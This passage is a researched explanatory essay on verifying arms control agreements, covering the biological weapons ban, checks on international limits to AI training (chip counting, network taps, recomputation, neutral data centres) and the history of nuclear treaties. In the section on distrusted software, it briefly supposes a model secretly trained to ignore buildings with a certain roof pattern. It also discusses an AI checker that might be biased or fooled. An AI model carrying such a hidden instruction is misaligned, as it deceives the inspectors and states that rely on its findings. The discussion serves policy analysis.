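Meanwhile, the convention's members have been negotiating a wider set of reforms, which need every member's consent. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification, and that Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at recent sessions. By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, at least informally, but they could still reject all of it. The daily reports mention no American plan for an AI system.

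The final session opened on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree that week, and that a path towards verification was still under discussion. Even if they agree, the draft would only set up another group to discuss how verification might work.

### Why laboratories are hard to judge

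The Biological Weapons Convention allows states to keep dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, so whether a state is violating it often depends on what the state intends. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The Soviet Union hid much of its large biological weapons programme inside civilian institutes.

Biology also has no useful equivalent of a significant quantity. Eight kilograms of plutonium cannot multiply, but bacteria that divide every half hour can in principle grow from a milligram to a kilogram in about ten hours. A laboratory could destroy its stock before inspectors arrived and grow it again after they left. Small violations matter much more than with missiles, because a single flask of certain viruses could start a pandemic.

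Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests starting with information that states already provide. AI could translate their annual reports, compare them with budgets, purchases and scientific papers, and point out gaps. A state would receive the reasons for any alert and have time to reply in writing. The article proposes a voluntary one-year trial.

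It also identifies a serious bias against open countries. Of the 113 states that submitted reports, 74 kept theirs restricted, so a system that used only public reports would cover only 39. If the system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of scientific papers, a country that published 1,000 relevant papers would get about ten false alerts, while a secretive one that published 20 would probably get none. States could avoid suspicion by publishing less, which would defeat the purpose of monitoring.

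Specialists disagree about how much AI can help. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) found both strong scepticism and considerable enthusiasm, but nobody who thought AI would be enough by itself. Some experts increasingly doubt that true verification is possible at all. Fluegel still wanted diplomats to use the opportunity, for instance by offering American AI tools to poorer countries that struggle to write their reports. The offer would act as an incentive, and better reports would help even if verification never came. The Trench was less hopeful because the officials in Geneva said so little about verification.

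A year later, the sceptics have the stronger argument about the proposal itself. The more modest trial is still worth running because it would need no new treaty and would show how many alerts lead to useful questions.

### Fake evidence and distrusted software

A state could forge its own records or fake evidence against a rival. The Trench notes that recent accusations about chemical and biological weapons have come with information warfare, in which one side called the evidence fake and the other insisted it was real. AI makes it easier to produce forgeries, and easier for a guilty state to dismiss a genuine video as a forgery.

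Cameras that sign their images make tampering easier to detect, but someone could still stage the scene. Outside evidence is a useful check, as it is for a DNA supplier's order book. Morić and Korda favour commercial satellite images partly because a government can publish them without revealing what its spy satellites can do. But the companies that supply these images are still subject to their own governments. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government programme.

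States also argue about who built the software. Critics have claimed that a program from the American company Palantir shapes the IAEA's conclusions about Iran. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that inspectors draw the conclusions and that AI only helps filter and order information, according to a meeting summary from Citizen Portal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states have given up nuclear weapons. In *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, Alvira (2026) hoped that treating AI for inspections as a technical matter would allow some cooperation at that year's conference on the treaty. The conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

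Sharing a model's code would not remove a rival's suspicion, because nobody can yet tell from a large model's weights how it will behave. Its maker could have trained it to ignore any building with a certain pattern on the roof. Rivals could instead agree on one set of signed images and each run their own model on it. A hidden instruction in one model would then make the two models disagree, unless both had copied it from the same source. The rivals would still need an inspector to find out which model was right.

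## Checking agreements that limit AI

Satellite images can be used to count bombers, but a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new AI model or answering customers' questions. Governments that agreed to limit AI would need other ways to check on each other, and in 2026 many of the people who build AI asked for such methods.

In late July an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which uses "pacing" to mean influencing when developers build AI above a given level of ability. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made their own commitments on a slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the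 proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. It reports that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already said they would rather slow down together. A company or country that slows down alone lets its rivals get ahead. Verification could reassure states that would slow down if they knew their rivals were doing the same. It would not reassure the states in Barrett's model, which do better by staying out of an agreement.

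### What a state would have to prove

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, uses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China as his test case in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Each country would declare every AI training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. This would warn each side of what the other is building but would not stop either from building it. Daley thinks the agreement is most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to be permanent would have little reason to join. The agreement would be voluntary only between the two states, since each would pass laws requiring its own companies to keep records.

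Suppose also that the threshold is 10^26 operations, and that an advanced chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would reach the threshold in

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. That is about 69 million chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour.

Each state has to show where its chips are, what it used them for, and that it has no large undeclared stock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way. It considers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so its checks would not apply to a university with a few dozen. Ruling out an undeclared stock is the hardest part. An inspector can confirm that a declared chip exists by looking at it, but she cannot search everywhere for undeclared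 ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, treats proving that no such stock exists as a separate problem.

### Counting chips and their working hours

Companies could report what they have, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, warns that such reports do not replace outside oversight.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors would visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could begin this immediately if they let the inspectors in.

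A chip might also prove its location. A server sends it a question and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond of the question being sent must have come from less than 150 kilometres away. This works only if the chip can protect the secret key that identifies it, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better security first.

Inspectors then have to account for how the chips were used. In a 30-day month, a data centre with 100,000 chips supplies 72 million chip-hours. If the owner keeps a register of jobs and inspectors can confirm 90 per cent of the hours, 7.2 million remain unconfirmed. That is about a tenth of what a threshold run needs, so the gaps from ten such months, or from ten such data centres in one month, would add up to about one run.

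Scher and Thiergart also favour a physical restriction that needs much less accounting. Engineers could arrange chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's short answers, but not the huge amounts of data that chips must constantly exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors would need to check the equipment and cables but wouldn't need to see the owner's code.

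### Fingerprints, samples and a neutral data centre

Where chips can still be used to train AI, inspectors need a record of the chips' work that the owner cannot alter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The device turns all the data passing through it into hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. Changing one letter of a document gives it a completely different hash, but the hash does not reveal what the document says.

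The other government receives the hashes and the owner keeps the data. This cryptographic commitment reveals none of the data, but if the owner later swaps in different data, the hashes won't match. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. A piece of glass splits the light in the cable and sends the same signal to both sides, so the owner can confirm that only correct hashes leave the building.

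Later the other government picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The formula for finding empty uranium drums also applies here. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, while 320 checks have a 27 per cent chance. These chances don't depend on the size of the data centre.

Cankaya and his colleagues designed the device mainly for data centres that answer users' questions. It monitors what enters and leaves, so it would detect a secret training run only indirectly, when someone tried to take the results out. Inspectors need records from inside the data centre to check the training itself.

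*OVIG* (2026) describes a way to check a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves snapshots of the model at regular intervals during training and commits to them. The checker chooses which intervals to repeat only after that, so the developer cannot prepare those intervals specially. The checker then loads one snapshot, runs the same training steps on the same data and compares the result with the next snapshot. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the results may not match exactly even if the developer was honest. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore describes a method that accepts small numerical differences. This method also lets checkers work on many parts of a run at the same time.

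Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the checker repeats 100 of them. If the developer misdescribed 5 per cent of the intervals, the checker has a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one of those. But repeating even 1 per cent of a threshold run would take 1,000 chips about 29 days, so the checker needs a substantial data centre of its own.

The checks also have to happen in a place that both governments trust, because the developer must bring its most valuable secrets there. Harack, who worked on the Oxford report, describes a guarded building that both sides oversee in *AI Verification* (2026). Its computers confirm that the developer's data matches the earlier commitments, carry out the agreed tests and release only the agreed result, for example that a run used no more computation than the developer declared. This is a form of structured transparency. The tests must also stay secret,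 because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who had seen the questions could train the model to pass.

### How the layers support each other

Baker and colleagues found no single method they would rely on. They describe six, any of which could in principle verify compliance alone if states implemented it fully:

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
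|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own log of its work | Both sides must trust the chip's makers |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether physical activity fits the declared work | Hard technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
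| Interviews | Staff accounts that inspectors can compare | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's help | Other countries cannot easily check it |

A power meter would still work if a chip's security features were flawed or if no employee was willing to report a violation. The first three layers give no information about an undeclared data centre, so finding one would depend on a report from someone who worked there, such as an engineer, or on spying, which doesn't need the suspected state's consent.

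Some proposed hardware would enforce agreements as well as check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews designs in which a large training run starts only after every party has signed an approval, much like Buterin's lock. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when one party doesn't answer. Baker and colleagues advise caution about any tool that both verifies and enforces, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use. A state that accepted such a lock would give others the power to stop its large training runs, a much larger concession than agreeing to be monitored.

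### What could start now and what would take years

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that verification was probably feasible even if governments needed it very soon. Most of the tools still needed years of research, but inspectors with enough access could often do the same job. Scher and Thiergart thought one of the quicker options, a secure processor added to existing chips, would take less than two years to design and test.

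Harack also expects the full system to take a few years, but he would begin with the secure enclaves that some AI chips already have. He would use them for checks that companies and their customers want anyway, such as proof of which model is running. He accepts that enclaves might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. His approach would therefore build experience with these checks and demand for them, but it would not protect a treaty between those two countries until the full system is ready. Inspectors could protect such a treaty sooner if both governments were alarmed enough to admit them.

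Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) later drafted an agreement for governments that are this alarmed. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research until people can develop superintelligent AI safely. These limits go much further than declaring large training runs, and a cheater would have more to gain, so the checks would have to be stricter.

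In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) suggests a smaller first step, in which AI companies would regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, to safety research and to serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. He argues that nearly every plan for pacing needs this, except those that switch the chips off, because a limit on research means little if nobody knows what the rest of the chips are used for. His group campaigns for pacing, but the argument also holds for people who only want the option of pacing.

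### What engineers had built by late 2026

The tests so far are tiny compared with the data centres they are meant for. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the project but gives no results.

The start-up Lucid Computing is running a second pilot on two servers with 16 H100 chips between them. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says the equipment will try to verify where the chips are, how people use them and which model is loaded. A government-funded institute will attack the system using a test plan that Lucid cannot see in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad. The project has 18 months and has so far published only targets. One is to estimate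 computation from electricity use to within 10 per cent. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error that large would leave 7.2 million chip-hours a month in doubt, the same amount as a register with a tenth of its entries unconfirmed. Lucid says that its system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

Enclaves have had more testing, including the OpenMined trials with GPT-2 and later with a small Google model. Harack thinks engineers could apply that approach at scale today. This seems too hopeful for the largest models, which matter most, since the AViD organisers report that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for training or running them.

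At the same workshop, a Harvard researcher presented a prototype that repeats a model's answers and tolerates small random differences between runs. Others reported progress on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. Producing these proofs used to take many orders of magnitude longer than the computation, but the gap has narrowed in the past two years. Most of this work concerns models already in use, whereas the declaration rule requires evidence about training, including how much computation it used. The organisers listed such evidence as a subject for future research.

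The device that Cankaya and his colleagues propose is still a design, though they expect a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. Of the 17 areas of engineering that Amodo's approach depends on, Amodo rated only four as active, according to *Fides*, an open-source software project that grew out of the same plans. Lucid says the basic algorithms have advanced well, but physical security and the installation of taps are behind schedule. Cankaya complains in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the field lacks skilled people and money.

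A treaty signed today to stop AI training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to check compliance, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026). Its author does not claim to be an expert but reaches much the same view as the specialists. Better verification tools would let the data centres switch back on for permitted work, making an agreement far less expensive and so easier to accept.

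Verification has attracted some interest in both the United States and China. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, compare methods based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure. They want joint research on tools that both countries could trust, though they do not speak for their governments.

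### Hidden chips, cheaper training and false alarms

Small errors in the inventory could matter a great deal. If a country owned 10 million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of 1 per cent, the missing 100,000 could complete a threshold run in about a month. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

Developers also keep finding ways to train models with less computation. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a run at one-eighth of the threshold would produce a model that once needed the full amount. Governments would get no warning, even though nobody had broken the rule. They could lower the threshold each year, but inspectors would then have to monitor many more sites, including some that do ordinary commercial work. Models can also gain abilities after training by spending longer on each question, which a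 rule about training does not cover. Daley still thinks it is sensible to monitor training for now, because large runs need so many chips and so much power.

Some alarms will come from faults. Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, points out that a failed match does not show whether somebody cheated or a chip made an error. If one honest record in 10,000 failed to match, a data centre with 3,200 checks a day would have a false alarm about every three days. Governments would miss real cheating if they dismissed every alarm, but they would soon abandon the agreement if they treated each one as a violation. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on steps for investigating the rest.

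### When an AI does the checking

Recomputation needs no judgement, because it only tests whether the numbers match closely enough. Some claims are harder to check. For example, a developer might declare that a run trained a model for drug discovery, and the other government might want to know whether the training data was really about drugs. Answering that requires reading the data, which an AI inside the neutral data centre could do without any foreign official seeing the data. Scher and Thiergart think an AI that both sides trusted could check complex claims in this way, but only if AI technology develops favourably.

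Outsiders have to place a great deal of trust in the AI checker because they can't see its evidence. A human inspector who reports a violation can usually point to what she saw, but the AI can give only one of a few agreed answers. If it favoured one country or had been fooled, outsiders would have little chance of noticing. The developer worries that an AI that has read all its secrets could reveal some of them in a long report. Limiting the checker to a few fixed answers reduces that danger, but it also gives the other side less reason to believe the answer.

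The two governments could each bring their own model and accept a result only when both models produce it, as they might with satellite images. Cankaya's draft applies a similar idea to the computers, with machines from different makers repeating the same work.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that if AI systems come to do much of the research in laboratories, developers could also train them to refuse work that would break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current kinds of AI after a few years of effort, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable systems. Because the developer would control the training, its rivals would also need to verify the training.

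### When better monitoring reveals too much

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Even a harmless-looking weekly report on how busy a country's chips are could help a rival learn its secrets. By combining the report with electricity data, satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, the rival could work out when a laboratory will finish its next model, or how quickly the country could turn its chips to military work. The AI that finds violations in the report can also draw these conclusions, and the rival can store the report and analyse it again in a few years with better AI.

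A government that fears this will share less. Its rival will then be less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival country will use that doubt to demand more proof. Providing that proof requires giving more access, which increases the government's fear. Better AI may restore some of the rival's confidence, but it also gives the government another reason to share less.

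Daley reasons from the history of arms control and does not measure how much any actual system would reveal. That depends largely on what the system reports and how often. If the neutral data centre reported once a quarter whether all large runs had been declared, a rival would learn very little else. But a threshold run takes only 29 days in the example above, so the report could come after the developer had finished the model and copied it. Weekly reports would give better warning but reveal more about the laboratory's schedule. The data centre could instead check continuously and report only when it found a problem, but the rival would have to trust that the absence of a report meant compliance.

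Daley's main proposal is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the fact that inspectors need from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to confirm what the system collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state, and it could not limit what spies learn by other means. He also wants experts from both sides to test the system together before negotiating positions become fixed, so that opponents could not raise a new technical doubt each time an agreement came close. Scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban in this way, but AI is changing too quickly to allow that much time.

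Testing can show how large a secret training run would have to be for inspectors to be likely to notice it, but not how much risk a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each side would accept.

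## What arms control achieved without a world enforcer

In the early 1960s, seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Washington and Moscow narrowed their dispute to between three and seven inspections a year but never agreed on a number. Opponents of a ban added that a bomb set off in a large enough cavern would shake the ground much less. Daley notes that this method could work but nobody knew how well, so opponents could assume the easiest conditions for cheating and supporters the hardest. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, under water and in space, where each side could detect the other's explosions from outside its territory. The treaty did not ban underground tests, and the superpowers went on to carry out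 more than 1,000 of them.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, though nobody could have forced them to. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union, or later Russia, has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since, so rivals do sometimes accept limits that no higher authority imposes.

### Enough to reassure, too little to help an attack

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) tries to explain which limits rivals will accept. In its theory, monitoring must be likely enough to expose cheating that cheating is not worthwhile. It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state gains more by keeping the agreement than by using what it learned to attack or to arm more effectively. Signing reveals nothing extra about the monitored state when spies or satellites are enough to detect cheating, but the two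 requirements can conflict when inspectors have to go on site.

Their model expresses the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving out the discount for future gains, a state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds within a given period, G is the value of success and k is the programme's cost. S is the total gain from the agreement, which the other side can offer as a reward for restraint and withdraw if it discovers a violation. τ is the chance that monitoring exposes a programme that has not yet succeeded.

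Suppose λ is 10 per cent, G is 100, k is 2 and S is 20. Monitoring then needs at least a 33 per cent chance of exposing the programme. If the programme could succeed twice as fast, raising λ to 20 per cent, monitoring would need an 88 per cent chance. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 60 per cent chance of exposing the programme would show the inspecting state how to attack successfully. The two states could then agree to limit the slow programme but not the fast one.

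The theory implies that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always find an agreement that suited them both. However little they trusted each other, they could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

Officials on both sides of the Cold War saw the problem. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. According to a secret American paper from 1963, Moscow mainly worried that inspectors might find new targets for American missiles. Coe and Vaynman cite both documents.

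Iraq in the 1990s is the most striking example. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while helping his opponents plot against him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. On this account, Iraq had no banned weapons but looked guilty because it resisted inspections that could have exposed Saddam to assassination.

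### How rare the agreements are

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year. The total is only slightly higher than the number of wars between states. It also includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so the number of agreements reached by consent is smaller.

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the cases important, but it is not evidence that fear of inspection caused all of the spending, since some governments would have armed anyway.

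The theory does explain well which weapons states chose to limit. In the 1920s and early 1930s the naval powers limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. Talks on air and land forces failed. An American proposal in 1964 to freeze nuclear missile forces also failed, but later talks produced limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman think the main difference was that satellites could by then count missile silos.

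### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites were much less useful for tracking the nuclear missiles that both superpowers had put on trucks by the early 1980s, because a truck can move at night. The Reagan administration proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have had the same right to look around American factories. The CIA recommended against any inspections.

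From 1986, American negotiators asked for much less. Each side would keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Votkinsk factory also made a missile that the treaty allowed, so the Americans devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals resisted inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to expose but would not help anyone attack.

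Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts that American inspectors stayed at a Russian missile factory for about two decades, partly under a later treaty, and X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile. Each government knew the other could hide some violations, but accepted this because a useful number of secret missiles would have been hard to build and deploy unnoticed. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, saying Russia had built a missile that violated the ban.

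### New START and its end

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Twice a year, each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with a unique number for each missile and bomber. It also sent a notice whenever one moved or changed status. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Inspectors could choose one missile at a base, and their hosts would open its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

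The lists made even a small number of inspections useful, because an inspector who found a missile with the wrong number of warheads had evidence that the whole declaration might be false. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before Covid interrupted them in 2020, and sent each other more than 25,000 notices over the life of the treaty.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checks and how much access inspectors get. New START scored 57, the INF Treaty 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. They chose the weights themselves, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the first two and the Biological Weapons Convention is large. They found that politics explained the exceptions better than the weapons' danger did. The most thorough checks were in agreements between two rivals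 who each wanted the same access to the other.

New START ended despite its thorough checks. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty's data exchanges a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend the treaty's limits mainly to that war and to American concern about China's growing arsenal.

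When New START expired in February 2026, Moscow and Washington reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, according to Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Moscow had offered to keep observing the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. By August the two sides were not even talking about it, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

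The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). It also gave no timetable, and Vladimir Putin said it would not force anyone to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has little reason to accept equal limits soon, because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000 (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

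### A ban without inspectors

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. It then greatly expanded its germ weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

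After the deaths in Sverdlovsk, other countries had good reason to ask for an inspection, though inspectors might not have proved what was going on. The Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to one. Daley points out that later negotiations on inspections ran into disputes over company secrets, defensive research and export controls. The convention probably helped make germ weapons disreputable, and most members seem never to have built any, but it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme.

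### What kept the other agreements going

The nuclear agreements had several advantages that the germ weapons ban lacked. The first was reciprocity. Each superpower let inspectors in partly to keep its own right to send them, and each could respond to a refusal by barring the other's inspectors. But reciprocity can also speed up an agreement's collapse. After Russia stopped sending New START data in 2023, the United States stopped sending its own.

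The danger from cheating was also limited. A few hidden missiles make little difference under a cap, so a cap needs less monitoring than a complete ban. Large forces take time to build, so if a spy noticed a new battleship in its first year, other navies still had time to start their own.

Joint experiments helped with technical disputes. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how to measure an explosion, and American officials suspected Soviet cheating. In 1988 each country's scientists measured a nuclear test at the other's site. The Americans measured the size of the blast by how fast the shock wave crushed a cable they had run down a hole near the bomb. The 1974 treaty entered into force in 1990, with new rules for checking compliance. The experiments were not the only reason for this progress, since the political thaw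 under Gorbachev had made them possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought that getting to know the American physicists mattered more than the measuring procedures, according to *Joint Verification Experiment* (Steiger, 2019).

### The threat in the background

None of these agreements had a world enforcer, but most had nuclear weapons behind them:

| Agreement | Did it rest on nuclear deterrence? |
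|---|---|
| Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 | No. Each power relied on its ability to build more ships |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Hardly. Nobody had much military use for the continent |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes. Both superpowers kept their weapons and went on testing underground |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partly. The United States gave up germ weapons partly because it had nuclear ones |
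| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes. Each side kept thousands of other nuclear weapons |
| New START, 2010 | Yes. 1,550 warheads were still enough to deter an attack |

Two kinds of pressure supported arms control. The first was the prospect that a state would resume building missiles if its rival cheated. This would only return the rival to where it would have been without the agreement, so on Nozick's test it is closer to withdrawing an offer than to making a threat. The second was nuclear retaliation, which is a threat on any test. It made the agreements safer to sign, because a state that failed to detect some cheating could still deter an attack.

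The history therefore supports the claim that rivals can limit weapons without a common authority over them, but gives much less support to the claim that they can do so without threatening each other. The naval treaties are the best evidence for the second claim, since they restrained spending on large warships for over a decade before nuclear weapons existed. But Japan and Germany abandoned naval limits in the 1930s, and the other powers had no peaceful way to make them comply.

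### Why AI and biology are harder

The failure to limit military aircraft between the world wars may be a better guide to AI than the missile treaties. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so spies could not tell how many bombers a country might have in a year's time. Inspectors could have helped. Allied officials had supervised German industry after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought the supervision worked, though Germany evaded some limits, for example by training pilots at a secret base in the Soviet Union. But states had inspected civilian industry this closely only where they could impose the inspections, as the Allies could on a defeated Germany. When Britain considered letting inspectors into its own depots, the Admiralty objected that they would see how low its stocks had fallen.

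Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could also have banned all motor vehicles and tractors along with tanks. Spies could easily have checked compliance, but no country would have given up its civilian vehicles. A ban on all large AI data centres would also be easy to check and would similarly mean giving up civilian uses, although the world did without such data centres much more recently than it did without tractors.

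*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the chances of limiting it. As Daley explains, it compares missile silos, which are easy to recognise and have no civilian use, with biotechnology equipment, which has both civilian and military uses. AI falls somewhere between the two. A large data centre, like a battleship, takes a long time to build and is hard to hide, but the work inside it is much easier to hide.

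Violations are also harder to punish when an agreement has many parties. Washington and Moscow could each answer a violation in kind. In an agreement with 50 members, a state that rearms to punish one violator also alarms the 48 members that complied. Few countries can train the most advanced AI today, so a first agreement might need only two or three members, but it would soon need more as training became cheaper. Biology already involves thousands of laboratories, and terrorist groups are not parties to any agreement, so they have no inspection rights that others could withdraw.

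A small lead may also matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. If being a few months ahead in AI gave a country lasting dominance, the reward for cheating would be far larger. In the earlier example, when G doubles from 100 to 200, the required chance of detection rises from 33 to 89 per cent. Nobody knows whether such a lead would last, but the comparison with nuclear weapons would fail even if governments only believed that it might.

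### Whether the obstacle is political

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear specialists Panda and James McKeon draw lessons from this history for verifying limits on AI. They warn against confusing the IAEA's job, which is to check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, with that of arms control inspectors, who check whether rival states are keeping a bargain with each other. They also argue that technology has limited what inspectors could do, but that the main obstacles have been political.

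Coe and Vaynman instead think domestic politics hinders arms control mostly because adequate inspections would expose too many secrets, which leaves each side unable to satisfy its own hawks. If they are right, better technical inspection methods could also remove much of the political opposition.

Each view fits some of the cases. Satellites made the 1972 limits possible, and a narrower kind of inspection rescued the INF negotiations. But New START lapsed because of Ukraine and China, even though both sides had accepted and used its inspections for years. An AI inspector that protected every secret would have helped a great deal in 1983 but probably little in 2026.

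David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, is more pessimistic. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025), he argues that Russia and China want to overturn the existing order, so they will never want the stability that the United States seeks from agreements. The INF Treaty is evidence against such a general claim, because Reagan signed it with a government he had called an "evil empire". Still, the details of an agreement matter only if governments want one, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* suggests that the United States and its rivals currently don't.

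Panda and McKeon advise against planning only for the worst case, since no inspection system can rule out every imaginable way of cheating. They also stress the tedious work of agreeing on definitions. New START, for example, counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. Negotiators on AI would have to decide whether ten linked data centres are carrying out one training run or ten.

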